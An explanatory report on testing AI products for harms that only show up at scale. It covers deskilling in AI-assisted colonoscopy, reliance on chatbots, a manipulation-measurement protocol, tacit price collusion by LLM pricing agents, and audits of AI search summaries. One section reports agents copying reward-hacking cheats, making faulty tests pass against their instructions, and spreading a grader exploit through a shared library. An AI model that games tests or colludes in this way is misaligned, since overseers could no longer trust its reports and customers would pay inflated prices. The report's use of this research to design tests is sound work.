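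People who rely on a system lose practice. A doctor whose software marks every growth, for example, rarely has to find one alone. Users also become less vigilant, because looking carefully seems pointless when the software is checking too. They begin to defer to the system as well. If it is right 99 times in 100, then 99 of every 100 checks only confirm a correct answer, so agreeing without checking starts to seem sensible. Vigilance may return as soon as the system is turned off, but a weakened skill takes practice to recover.

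### Three designs

In a withdrawal test, testers take the system away and measure how well people do without it. Comparing this result with the same people's unaided performance before they had the system shows how the people have changed. Comparing their performance with the system to that same baseline shows how much the system helps. Testers can't use people's assisted scores to estimate how well they will do unaided afterwards. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and predictions based on their assisted scores were too high.

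A withdrawal test alone doesn't show why performance changed. If people score 70 before, 90 with the system and 68 after it, they seem to have lost two points. But a similar group that never had the system might have improved from 70 to 76 through practice. A randomised trial assigns people to the system by chance and compares the changes:

(U₁ − U₀ with the system) − (U₁ − U₀ without it) = (68 − 70) − (76 − 70) = −8.

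The system's users ended up eight points behind, mostly because they missed out on learning.

In a long follow-up, testers observe people for months or years as they use the system in their own way. This can reveal slow changes that a short trial would miss, but the heaviest users may have differed from everyone else at the start. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among users with no connection to the elite contests, a practice style associated with AI was linked to slower improvement. Among entrants who had reached the university contest ICPC, a shift towards that style was linked to better performance without AI. One explanation is that people who use AI to supplement their practice get through contests held without AI, while those who use it to replace practice do not. A tester who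 looked only at the elite group might conclude that AI helps everyone learn.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known withdrawal test comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

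At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. As part of a trial, it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used the days without AI to study how doctors performed unaided once AI was part of their routine. It compared the three months before the software was introduced with the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the software.

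The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average. In procedures done without AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89). The software was off during these procedures, so wrong outputs could not have misled the doctors while they worked.

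The number of advanced adenomas per procedure barely changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. Doctors found six cancers before and eight after, too few to compare. The fall also varied greatly between centres.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
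| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at centres 1 and 3 could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why those two centres fell furthest, but it doesn't easily explain a fall in the overall average unless the centres happened to start the study during an unusually good spell.

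### Other explanations for the fall

A change in workload is a more serious rival explanation. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors may have hurried, which would lead them to find less. The study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) considers this omission important.

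The patients changed too. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the detection rate, but the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, though they split age into only two groups, under 60 and over. Patients from the waiting list may also have differed in unrecorded ways. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists season and longer-term trends as other possible causes.

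In the second period, doctors using the AI software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it in the first, although that difference could be chance. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which such software raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. The same eight-point gain in Poland, with nothing else changing, would have brought the rate to about 36%. Either this software did little for these doctors, or something in the second period lowered detection both with and without it. Hurried work, patients with fewer adenomas, or a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for could have had that effect.

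Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because doctors in the comparison groups had already lost skill from using it. Zhou finds this hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI. In reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues called it hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real. That description is fair, because the study gives good reason to test for a loss of skill but doesn't establish how much of the six-point fall came from AI.

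### How many procedures a test needs

A tester planning to repeat the study can work out how many procedures it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22% at the 5% significance level, a study needs about 810 procedures in each group (7.85 × (0.2016 + 0.1716) / 0.0036). The Polish study had 795 and 648, which gave it roughly a 75% chance.

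The formula treats every procedure as independent, although procedures by the same doctor are related. In Poland, the detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors. The five women therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the drop in detections. If doctors differ this much in how they react, the result depends heavily on which doctors take part.

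To allow for this, let τ be the standard deviation of the true change from one doctor to another, and k the number of doctors. The variance of the average change is then

[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n + τ²/k.

Collecting more procedures shrinks only the first term. If τ is eight points, a value assumed for illustration, a study with 19 doctors would need about 3,060 procedures in each period instead of 810, and a study with 40 doctors would need about 1,250. With 13 doctors or fewer, no number of procedures would be enough, so recruiting more doctors is usually better than collecting more procedures from each.

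Showing that a product is safe takes more data than showing that it isn't. If a hospital promises that unaided detection will fall by no more than three percentage points, the whole 95% interval for the change has to stay above −3. A result of "no significant change" isn't enough, because a small study would almost always produce one. Even if the true change is zero, a study needs about 3,500 procedures in each period to have an 80% chance of meeting this requirement, before allowing for differences between doctors.

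### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

The main contrary evidence comes from *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026). The study followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

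| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain of over four points almost disappeared after adjustment, partly because their later patients were older. Among the experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse.

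Pedersen and colleagues note that the doctors in Poland worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. A temporary drop in vigilance could therefore appear in Poland and fade in Norway. The studies also used different measures, so a doctor who began to miss tiny adenomas would do worse in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it.

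The Norwegian result doesn't exclude a loss either. For the experienced doctors, the interval runs from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise. A hospital couldn't use it to show that it is keeping its promise of a loss of "no more than three points". If the promise is meant to cover software failures, the timing is wrong too, because patients would depend on what doctors can do on the first day without AI, not months later.

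A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline. But Henry and East, in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), point out that doctors in the study found invasive cancer in 1.8% of procedures without AI and only 0.7% with it. They suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths, in which case finding more adenomas might no longer predict fewer cancers. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers answer that the comparison rests on 31 cancers against 16, that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm and so doctors hardly needed AI to find them, and that unrecorded differences between patients are a likelier cause. Either way, a tester should count serious growths separately, because finding many more harmless ones can raise the total and hide a drop in serious ones.

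### Learning with and without help

A before-and-after comparison could show experienced doctors losing a skill but miss beginners who never acquire it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have and provide little evidence of whether they are forming new ones.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant that could produce complete, correct code. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, or 0.74 standard deviations, though with so few people the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The gap was widest on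 debugging questions, perhaps because programmers without AI had met more errors and fixed them themselves. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. These groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

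In one pilot for this experiment, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. About 25% did so in the next pilot, despite stricter instructions. When people in a comparison group use AI, the measured effect shrinks. In response, Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran a cleaner test of harm from benign outputs. They gave people fraction problems and gave some of them an assistant that already had the right answers, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of these three problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone.

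Part of that gap arose because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could stay in by copying the answers. This rule removed 43 of 163 people from the comparison group but only six of 191 from the AI group. The second experiment screened people with a test before AI was available, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.20 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.36). People who had used AI also skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but this difference could easily be chance.

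The loss appears real but small after about 15 minutes. It was concentrated in people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. A product team could test this directly by randomly assigning some users to a version that gives hints first.

### Growing reliance on chatbots

Reliance can also grow without any loss of skill. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it act warmer and more eager for a relationship with some people, and colder and more formal with others.

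The warmer versions increased reliance, meaning that people wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions or acted on its advice, by only 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by 6.0 points. The topic had a larger effect on reliance. People assigned to emotional conversations scored 8.6 points higher than those assigned to politics. That gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, so a one-week trial would have underestimated it. By contrast, the warmer versions' lead in engagement ratings shrank from 11 points in the first session to four by the twentieth.

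Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or on social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals exclude all but small average effects. However, everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the results don't show what four weeks without one would have done.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the same gap. In its four-week trial with 981 people, those who used ChatGPT for longer each day became more emotionally dependent on it. The trial randomised the topic and whether people typed or spoke, but not the amount of use, so people inclined to dependence may have chatted more.

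Questionnaires also measure what people say about their reliance rather than what they do. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) added a behavioural task to a five-day trial of relationship advice with 992 people. At the end, participants listed alternative uses for a household object while an AI offered some impossible ones. They believed that part of their bonus depended on the ideas being plausible. A tester can count how many impossible ideas people accept. The trial's main result was that attitudes to the AI changed more through repeated use than through personalisation, which is another reason to include a group that doesn't use the product.

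### A protocol for measuring influence

Google DeepMind has published a detailed protocol for measuring how conversations change people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, applied it to Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. It goes as follows:

1. Participants rate their view on a scale from 0 to 100, such as their support for a policy or preference between two supplements.
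2. A random third read one-sided information cards. The others have a conversation of at least five exchanges with a model that argues for one side.
3. Participants rate their view again.
4. They decide whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or consulting an adviser.
5. They decide whether to give up some of their bonus for it, by donating, investing or ordering a trial of the supplement.
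6. The researchers reveal what was fictitious and check with a quiz that participants have understood.

The researchers gave the model a covert goal in every conversation and, in half of them, also told it to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear. So its outputs were not all benign, and the results don't show how often Gemini manipulates ordinary users. In the policy conversations, the model used a manipulative technique in 30.3% of responses when told to and in 8.8% when given only the goal.

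Even so, the policy results bear directly on benign outputs. Both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between them, although one used manipulative techniques more than three times as often. Counting bad responses would therefore have been a poor guide to the effect on people. Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company can't assume that a test on Americans covers its other users.

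To test an ordinary product, a red team can use the same design without the covert goal. One group gets the product as sold and the other gets static reference material. After some weeks, both groups judge cases that include a few planted mistakes, and participants lose part of their bonus for each mistake they accept. The difference in how many mistakes the two groups accept measures deference, and the company can set a limit on that difference beforehand.

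### When losing a skill is a harm

Few people mind that calculators have made them slower at long division. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the study's result may show "skill reallocation" rather than damage. If software reliably spots growths, doctors can give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding how to handle what they find. They consider this reallocation unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the software is missing, degraded or wrong.

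Whether the benefit of AI outweighs the loss of unaided skill depends partly on how often the software is available. At a hypothetical hospital, doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before AI, and now find them in 36% with it and 22% without it. If AI is on for a share a of procedures, the overall detection rate in percent is 36a + 22(1 − a), which exceeds 28 once a is above about 43%. If the software runs nine days in ten, the rate is about 35%. In the Polish data, no level of availability would restore the earlier rate of 28.4%, because detection in the second period was lower than that both with AI and without it.

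An average can hide harm to individual patients, though. A patient who arrives on the tenth day gets a worse examination than before, without having been asked to accept the exchange. Patients are also at risk when the software is running but wrong, since the doctor then needs the skill that has faded. Levartovsky and Kopylov raise this second concern in a letter alongside van de Sande's. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the bowel wall when AI was on, and fear that doctors will wait for the software's markings instead of searching. The doctor and the software would then both miss growths that the software can't recognise.

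A lower unaided score isn't automatically a harm, so the reallocation argument is correct on that point. In most cases, a red team can decide whether it is a harm by checking what the deploying organization has promised. A hospital that promises only a higher detection rate with AI can let the unaided rate fall. But if it promises that doctors can take over at any time, that fall breaks the promise. Similarly, a promise that a person understands every code change is broken if reviewers can no longer read code. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the software off.

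Beginners are a harder case because they can't trade away a skill they never had. If a firm's senior programmers check the AI's work, its juniors can do without that skill for a few years, but the firm will then need new seniors who have it.

### Ethics and duration

A withdrawal test may deprive someone of help, and whether that is acceptable depends on how strong the evidence is that the help works. An ethics board in Poland waived patients' consent because colonoscopy with and without AI were both routine care. In Norway the doctors gave consent, and patients could opt out of the registry that supplied the data. The benefits are also less certain in practice than in trials. At Zhou's own hospital, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients when they used AI and 41.8% when they didn't. Where a system clearly protects people, a tester can measure unaided skill on recorded or simulated cases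 instead of on patients.

Another difficulty is that removing the assistant without warning, as Liu and colleagues did, is harmless when people are working on fractions but reckless in an operating theatre. Participants in the DeepMind study believed in charities and supplements that didn't exist, so the researchers needed a thorough debriefing and supervision by an ethics board chaired by independent academics. Employees also worry that managers will use their scores against them, so the tester should report results only for groups. Individual scores would be unreliable anyway. Budzyń and colleagues, for example, had too few procedures per doctor to judge any one doctor.

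A test should last long enough for the change it measures to appear. Lower persistence appeared within 15 minutes in the fraction experiments, while reliance on chatbots was still growing after four weeks. Loss of practice among experts may take months. The Norwegian trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025, longer than most AI products go without a major update. No company will delay a release that long, but it can run a short randomised trial before release and commit to withdrawal tests after three and twelve months of use, with the limits fixed in advance. Each withdrawal test should measure people's performance on their first day without the system and again a few weeks later, to distinguish a lapse of attention from a lost skill.

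## Simulating markets and groups of agents before release

Some structural harms appear as soon as enough copies of a product, or enough competing products, interact, as with the thousand drivers on road A. Others, such as loss of skill, can take months to appear. A developer can create these interactions before release by running the copies together in a simulation.

Suppose a company sells shops an AI assistant that sets their prices, and promises that the assistant won't push average prices more than 5% above the competitive level, even if every shop in town uses it. A simulation that tests this promise has six parts.

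| Part | For the pricing assistant |
|---|---|
| Agents | One copy of the assistant for each shop, with the instructions a shopkeeper would give it |
| Rules of the environment | A formula that turns all the shops' prices into sales and profits |
| What each agent observes | Its own sales and profit, and perhaps its rivals' prices |
| Repeated rounds | A few hundred days of trading, so that the agents can react to one another |
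| Group-level measure | The average price once the market settles |
| Benchmark for harm | The price that competing shops would charge |

A price of $5.50 for a cup of coffee is an ordinary business output, so a tester can see the harm only by comparing the market's average price with the benchmark.

### Two cafés and two benchmarks

Suppose two cafés on the same street each spend $1 to make a cup of coffee. In a day, each café sells

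100 − 20 × (its own price) + 10 × (its rival's price)

cups. The competitive price is the one at which neither café can earn more by changing its own price alone. If the rival charges r dollars, a café earns most by charging 3 + r/4. If both follow this rule, they end up at $4, because 3 + 4/4 = 4. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both cafés would charge to earn the most, which is $5.50.

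At $5.50, each café is tempted to undercut the other. If one drops its price to $4.38 while its rival stays at $5.50, it earns about $228 that day instead of $202.50. But if the rival then switches to $4 for good, the café can earn no more than $180 a day, so within two days it loses more than it gained from the cut. Two sellers who expect this can keep prices high without speaking to each other, which economists call tacit collusion.

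Researchers often measure collusion by the share of the possible extra profit that sellers capture:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit, π_N the profit at the competitive price and π_M the profit at the monopoly price. A similar index uses prices instead of profits.

| Price at both cafés | Cups sold by each | Profit of each | Profit index | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
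| $4.00 (competitive) | 60 | $180.00 | 0 | 0 |
| $5.00 | 50 | $200.00 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| $5.50 (monopoly) | 45 | $202.50 | 1 | 1 |
| $7.00 | 30 | $180.00 | 0 | 2 |

At $7, a coffee costs 75% more than the competitive price, but the cafés have lost so many customers that the profit index is back to zero. A company that makes a promise about prices should therefore measure prices directly rather than rely on the profit index.

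### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) simulated a two-firm market of this kind with GPT-4 agents and a more realistic demand formula. Each agent set a price in each of 300 rounds. Before each choice, it received both firms' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 rounds, along with the notes it had written in the previous round. It was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was a computer, and the two agents could communicate only through their prices.

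Every agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. One version of the prompt added that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability, and the other added that pricing below a competitor typically leads to more sales. Neither version mentioned collusion, and a shopkeeper might easily write either one.

With a cost of 1 per unit, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. Across 21 runs per prompt, agents with the prompt about sales charged 1.69 on average over the last 50 rounds, about halfway between the two. Agents with the prompt about profitability charged significantly more, sometimes even more than the monopoly price, and earned close to monopoly profits. When Fish and colleagues asked, both kinds of agent answered that lower prices would sell more units, so the price difference didn't come from a difference in knowledge.

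To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a plan to avoid a price war. This raised the agent's next price by 0.04 on average, while notes about undercutting lowered it by about as much. With the profitability prompt, a rival's price cut of 0.10 was associated with the agent cutting its own price by about 0.01 in the next round. That is a weak punishment, so habit as well as the threat of retaliation may have kept prices high.

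In February 2026, the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profitability prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, so a much more capable model still priced well above the competitive level.

### What later experiments found

Later researchers confirmed that language models can keep prices high without an agreement, but disputed how easily this would happen in real markets. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in markets run mostly by the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told patient agents to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted agents to maximise it over a short one.

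| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ, as they usually do in practice. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) found that collusion depended more on which models the sellers used than on whether those models differed. In markets of four identical sellers, Claude captured 79% of the possible extra profit, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT captured none because its prices drifted above the monopoly level, like those of the cafés charging $7, not because its sellers competed. Mixed markets overall were not significantly less collusive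 than uniform ones, and mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than uniform markets of the same models. Lee used each provider's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so the ranking may not apply to the models a large retailer would buy.

The information that agents receive can matter as much as the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents that saw a full history of their rivals' prices kept prices high. When the researchers hid rivals' prices and gave agents summaries instead of full histories, prices moved much closer to the competitive level. Asking agents for a set of probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. The researchers conclude that an auditor can't assess a pricing agent from its model and prompt alone. The tester has to simulate the product as customers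 will run it, including its data feeds.

Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which telling agents not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

### Rents and shared software

The best-known real case involves RealPage, a US company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) studied rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. During the 2008–2010 recession, landlords who used pricing software charged less than other landlords and filled more of their flats. During the recovery, they charged more and filled fewer. Part of the software's effect was therefore to help landlords respond to the market, which isn't harmful.

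To look for coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated renters' demand and tested whether rents were better explained by each landlord maximising its own profit or by landlords with the same program maximising their joint profit, as a single owner would. The data favoured joint profit among users of the same program, but not across rival programs. The estimated cost to renters was $25 a month per home. Slides by Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) give an estimate of $53, so the size of the effect is far less certain than its direction. They also stress that their test doesn't detect an act of coordination.

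This supports the prediction that shared pricing software can raise prices, but it provides little evidence about the mechanism in the simulations. The US Justice Department alleged that RealPage's software used private data from competing landlords and had features that limited rent decreases, and that the company hosted meetings where competitors shared sensitive information. The agents in the study by Fish and colleagues had no such data, features or meetings. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would stop the software from using competitors' private data to set current rents, a channel that was absent from the simulated markets.

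The software could also have changed rents without collusion. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* that pooled information can alter prices even when every landlord acts independently. According to a summary on the blog Managerial Econ (2026), Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue that sharing occupancy data makes landlords compete harder. The courts haven't resolved the question. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court approved settlements in October 2026, but the defendants who settled deny wrongdoing.

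### Agents that copy a cheat

Agents working together can also behave differently from agents working alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Making the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating.

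Some agents could also open a record of their teammates' code. In most experiments, an automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so it accepted code that cheated and rejected honest work. The main experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
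| A record containing an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A record containing a cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The experiments are relevant even though these cheats are not benign outputs, because a clean test of single agents would have predicted little of the cheating. A tester who measured a 7% rate would expect about one cheater in a team of 16. If agents cheat independently, the chance that a team has at least one cheater is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69%. If the automatic check accepts a cheater's code and the other 15 agents see it, about 14 of them will cheat too, at the rate Vaid measured.

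Even that calculation starts from too low a rate of cheating. When Vaid put agents in live teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. The cause was a sentence telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when given that sentence, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't given it. The original single-agent test had omitted the sentence, though a real team's instructions might well include it.

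Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds if honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% if they posted warnings. On the only other problem in the network experiment, no agent copied the cheat, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when it could see an accepted cheat.

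Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but agents can also start cheating on their own. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind report on 100 agents working on 71 open problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the exploit had spread through a shared library and the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

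It is harder to tell whether agents lead one another to cheat in real incidents than in controlled experiments, where the tester decides which agents see the cheat. In one case described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents probably found a message board of exploits only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Before release, a red team can plant a shortcut that breaks a rule in the shared records of some teams of agents, present it as accepted practice, and compare how many agents break the rule with and without it.

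### Whether simulated people behave like people

When the product is an AI agent, the simulation can use the real product, so those agents don't have to resemble people. But many simulations also need customers, drivers or reviewers, and a language model playing one of these roles may not behave as a real person would.

This could decide the result for road A. Suppose the app recommends A to all 1,000 drivers as the fastest route, and those who ignore the advice take B. If 90% of simulated drivers follow the advice, 900 cars use A and the trip takes 28 minutes, three more than on B, so A is not the fastest route. If only 70% of real drivers would follow it, the trip takes 24 minutes and the app is right. The tester needs to know whether more than 75% of real drivers follow the advice, which is easier to learn from past trips than from a language model.

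Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 agents clearly differ from people in how they respond when future profits count for less. People in laboratory markets collude less in that case. When the researchers told the agents to prefer earlier profits, the average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. A tester who used these agents to predict the behavior of impatient shopkeepers would probably be wrong.

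People can also produce the harm without AI agents. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), human sellers wrote their own pricing rules on a realistic dashboard. Design features meant to help them avoid price wars led them to charge more than the competitive price, and advice from a language model didn't add to the effect. A company therefore has to test its dashboard with people, even if sellers approve every pricing rule.

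### Checking a simulation against known outcomes

Before trusting a simulation on an unknown outcome, a tester should see whether it gets known ones right. A sensible order is:

1. **Test one agent alone.** Fish and colleagues first made each of five models the only seller in a market. GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three runs, and the other four models never did. High prices from a model that fails this test may be simple incompetence.
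2. **Run a case that should be harmless.** In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, two short-sighted sellers charged roughly the competitive price, as theory predicts. If they had charged much more, the fault would probably have been in the simulation.
3. **Reproduce a real outcome.** Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted it, but not when only one did. A tester can simulate both situations, with the prompts and demand formula fixed in advance, and check that margins rise only in the right one.
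4. **Predict another real case.** The tester shouldn't use this case to build or adjust the simulation, because anyone can make a model fit a result they already know.

A language model's training data may have described the petrol study, and the model may simply repeat the study's conclusion. The tester should change the product, names and numbers, and check that the result still holds. A simulation that passes all four steps may still fail for a very different market. The last two steps are especially difficult for language models that set prices because, as Keppo and colleagues note, firms began using them too recently for there to be much public data.

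The tester should then repeat the simulation with different prompts, models and data feeds, and judge the product by the worst plausible result. An average would be misleading because the company can't choose its customers' prompts. In the markets run by Fish and colleagues, even the prompt about sales left prices 15% above the competitive level, so an assistant that behaved this way would break the 5% promise.

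A new model version requires a new simulation. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The two studies also used different tasks, so their results don't show that the newer Claude is safer in general.

Each simulated market counts as only one observation, however many rounds it has, because its prices depend on one another. If the promise holds in 20 out of 20 markets, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, even with the same prompts, models and demand formula.

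## Auditing a deployed product together with its users

Once a product is in use, testers can study real users instead of guessing how people will behave, and outsiders can often do this without the company's help. Suppose a search company promises website owners that the AI summaries above its search results won't reduce their visits by more than 10%. Even if every summary is accurate and readers are glad to have it, enough readers may stop clicking through that the owners lose visits whose revenue pays for the articles being summarized.

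### Four ways to look from outside

The simplest audit sends a product many queries and records the answers. The method descends from studies of discrimination in housing and employment, and *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) recounts their history. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviews 62 algorithm audits and sorts the problems they examined into discrimination, distortion, exploitation and misjudgement. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) applies the query method to Google's search summaries, covering when they appear, how good their sources are and whether they represent those sources faithfully. Website owners can learn from such an audit how often summaries appear, but not what readers do after seeing them.

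Auditors can also create several simulated accounts, often called sock puppets, give each one an age and some habits, and compare what the product shows them. This reveals whether the product treats different kinds of users differently. But simulated users click only when programmed to, so they can't show whether summaries discourage people from clicking.

To see how people respond to a deployed product, auditors need records that real users agree to share. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing data from a panel of Google users. Panel members clicked a search result in 15% of visits to pages without an AI summary and in 8% of visits to pages with one. However, Google shows summaries where it expects them to be useful. Someone who asks for the boiling point of water might not have clicked a result even without a summary, so the comparison can't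 establish how many clicks the summaries prevented.

*Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "sociotechnical audit" for a study that combines an algorithm audit with a user audit. The algorithm audit varies the system's inputs and observes its outputs. The user audit varies what consenting people see and measures how it affects them.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, registered an experiment of this form. A browser extension removed the summaries from Google's results for some randomly chosen users and left them in place for others. According to the trade publication PPC Land, 1,065 desktop users took part. The researchers report on ProMarket that over two weeks, a summary reduced clicks on unpaid results by 39.8% when it appeared, and that searches without any click rose by 34.5%.

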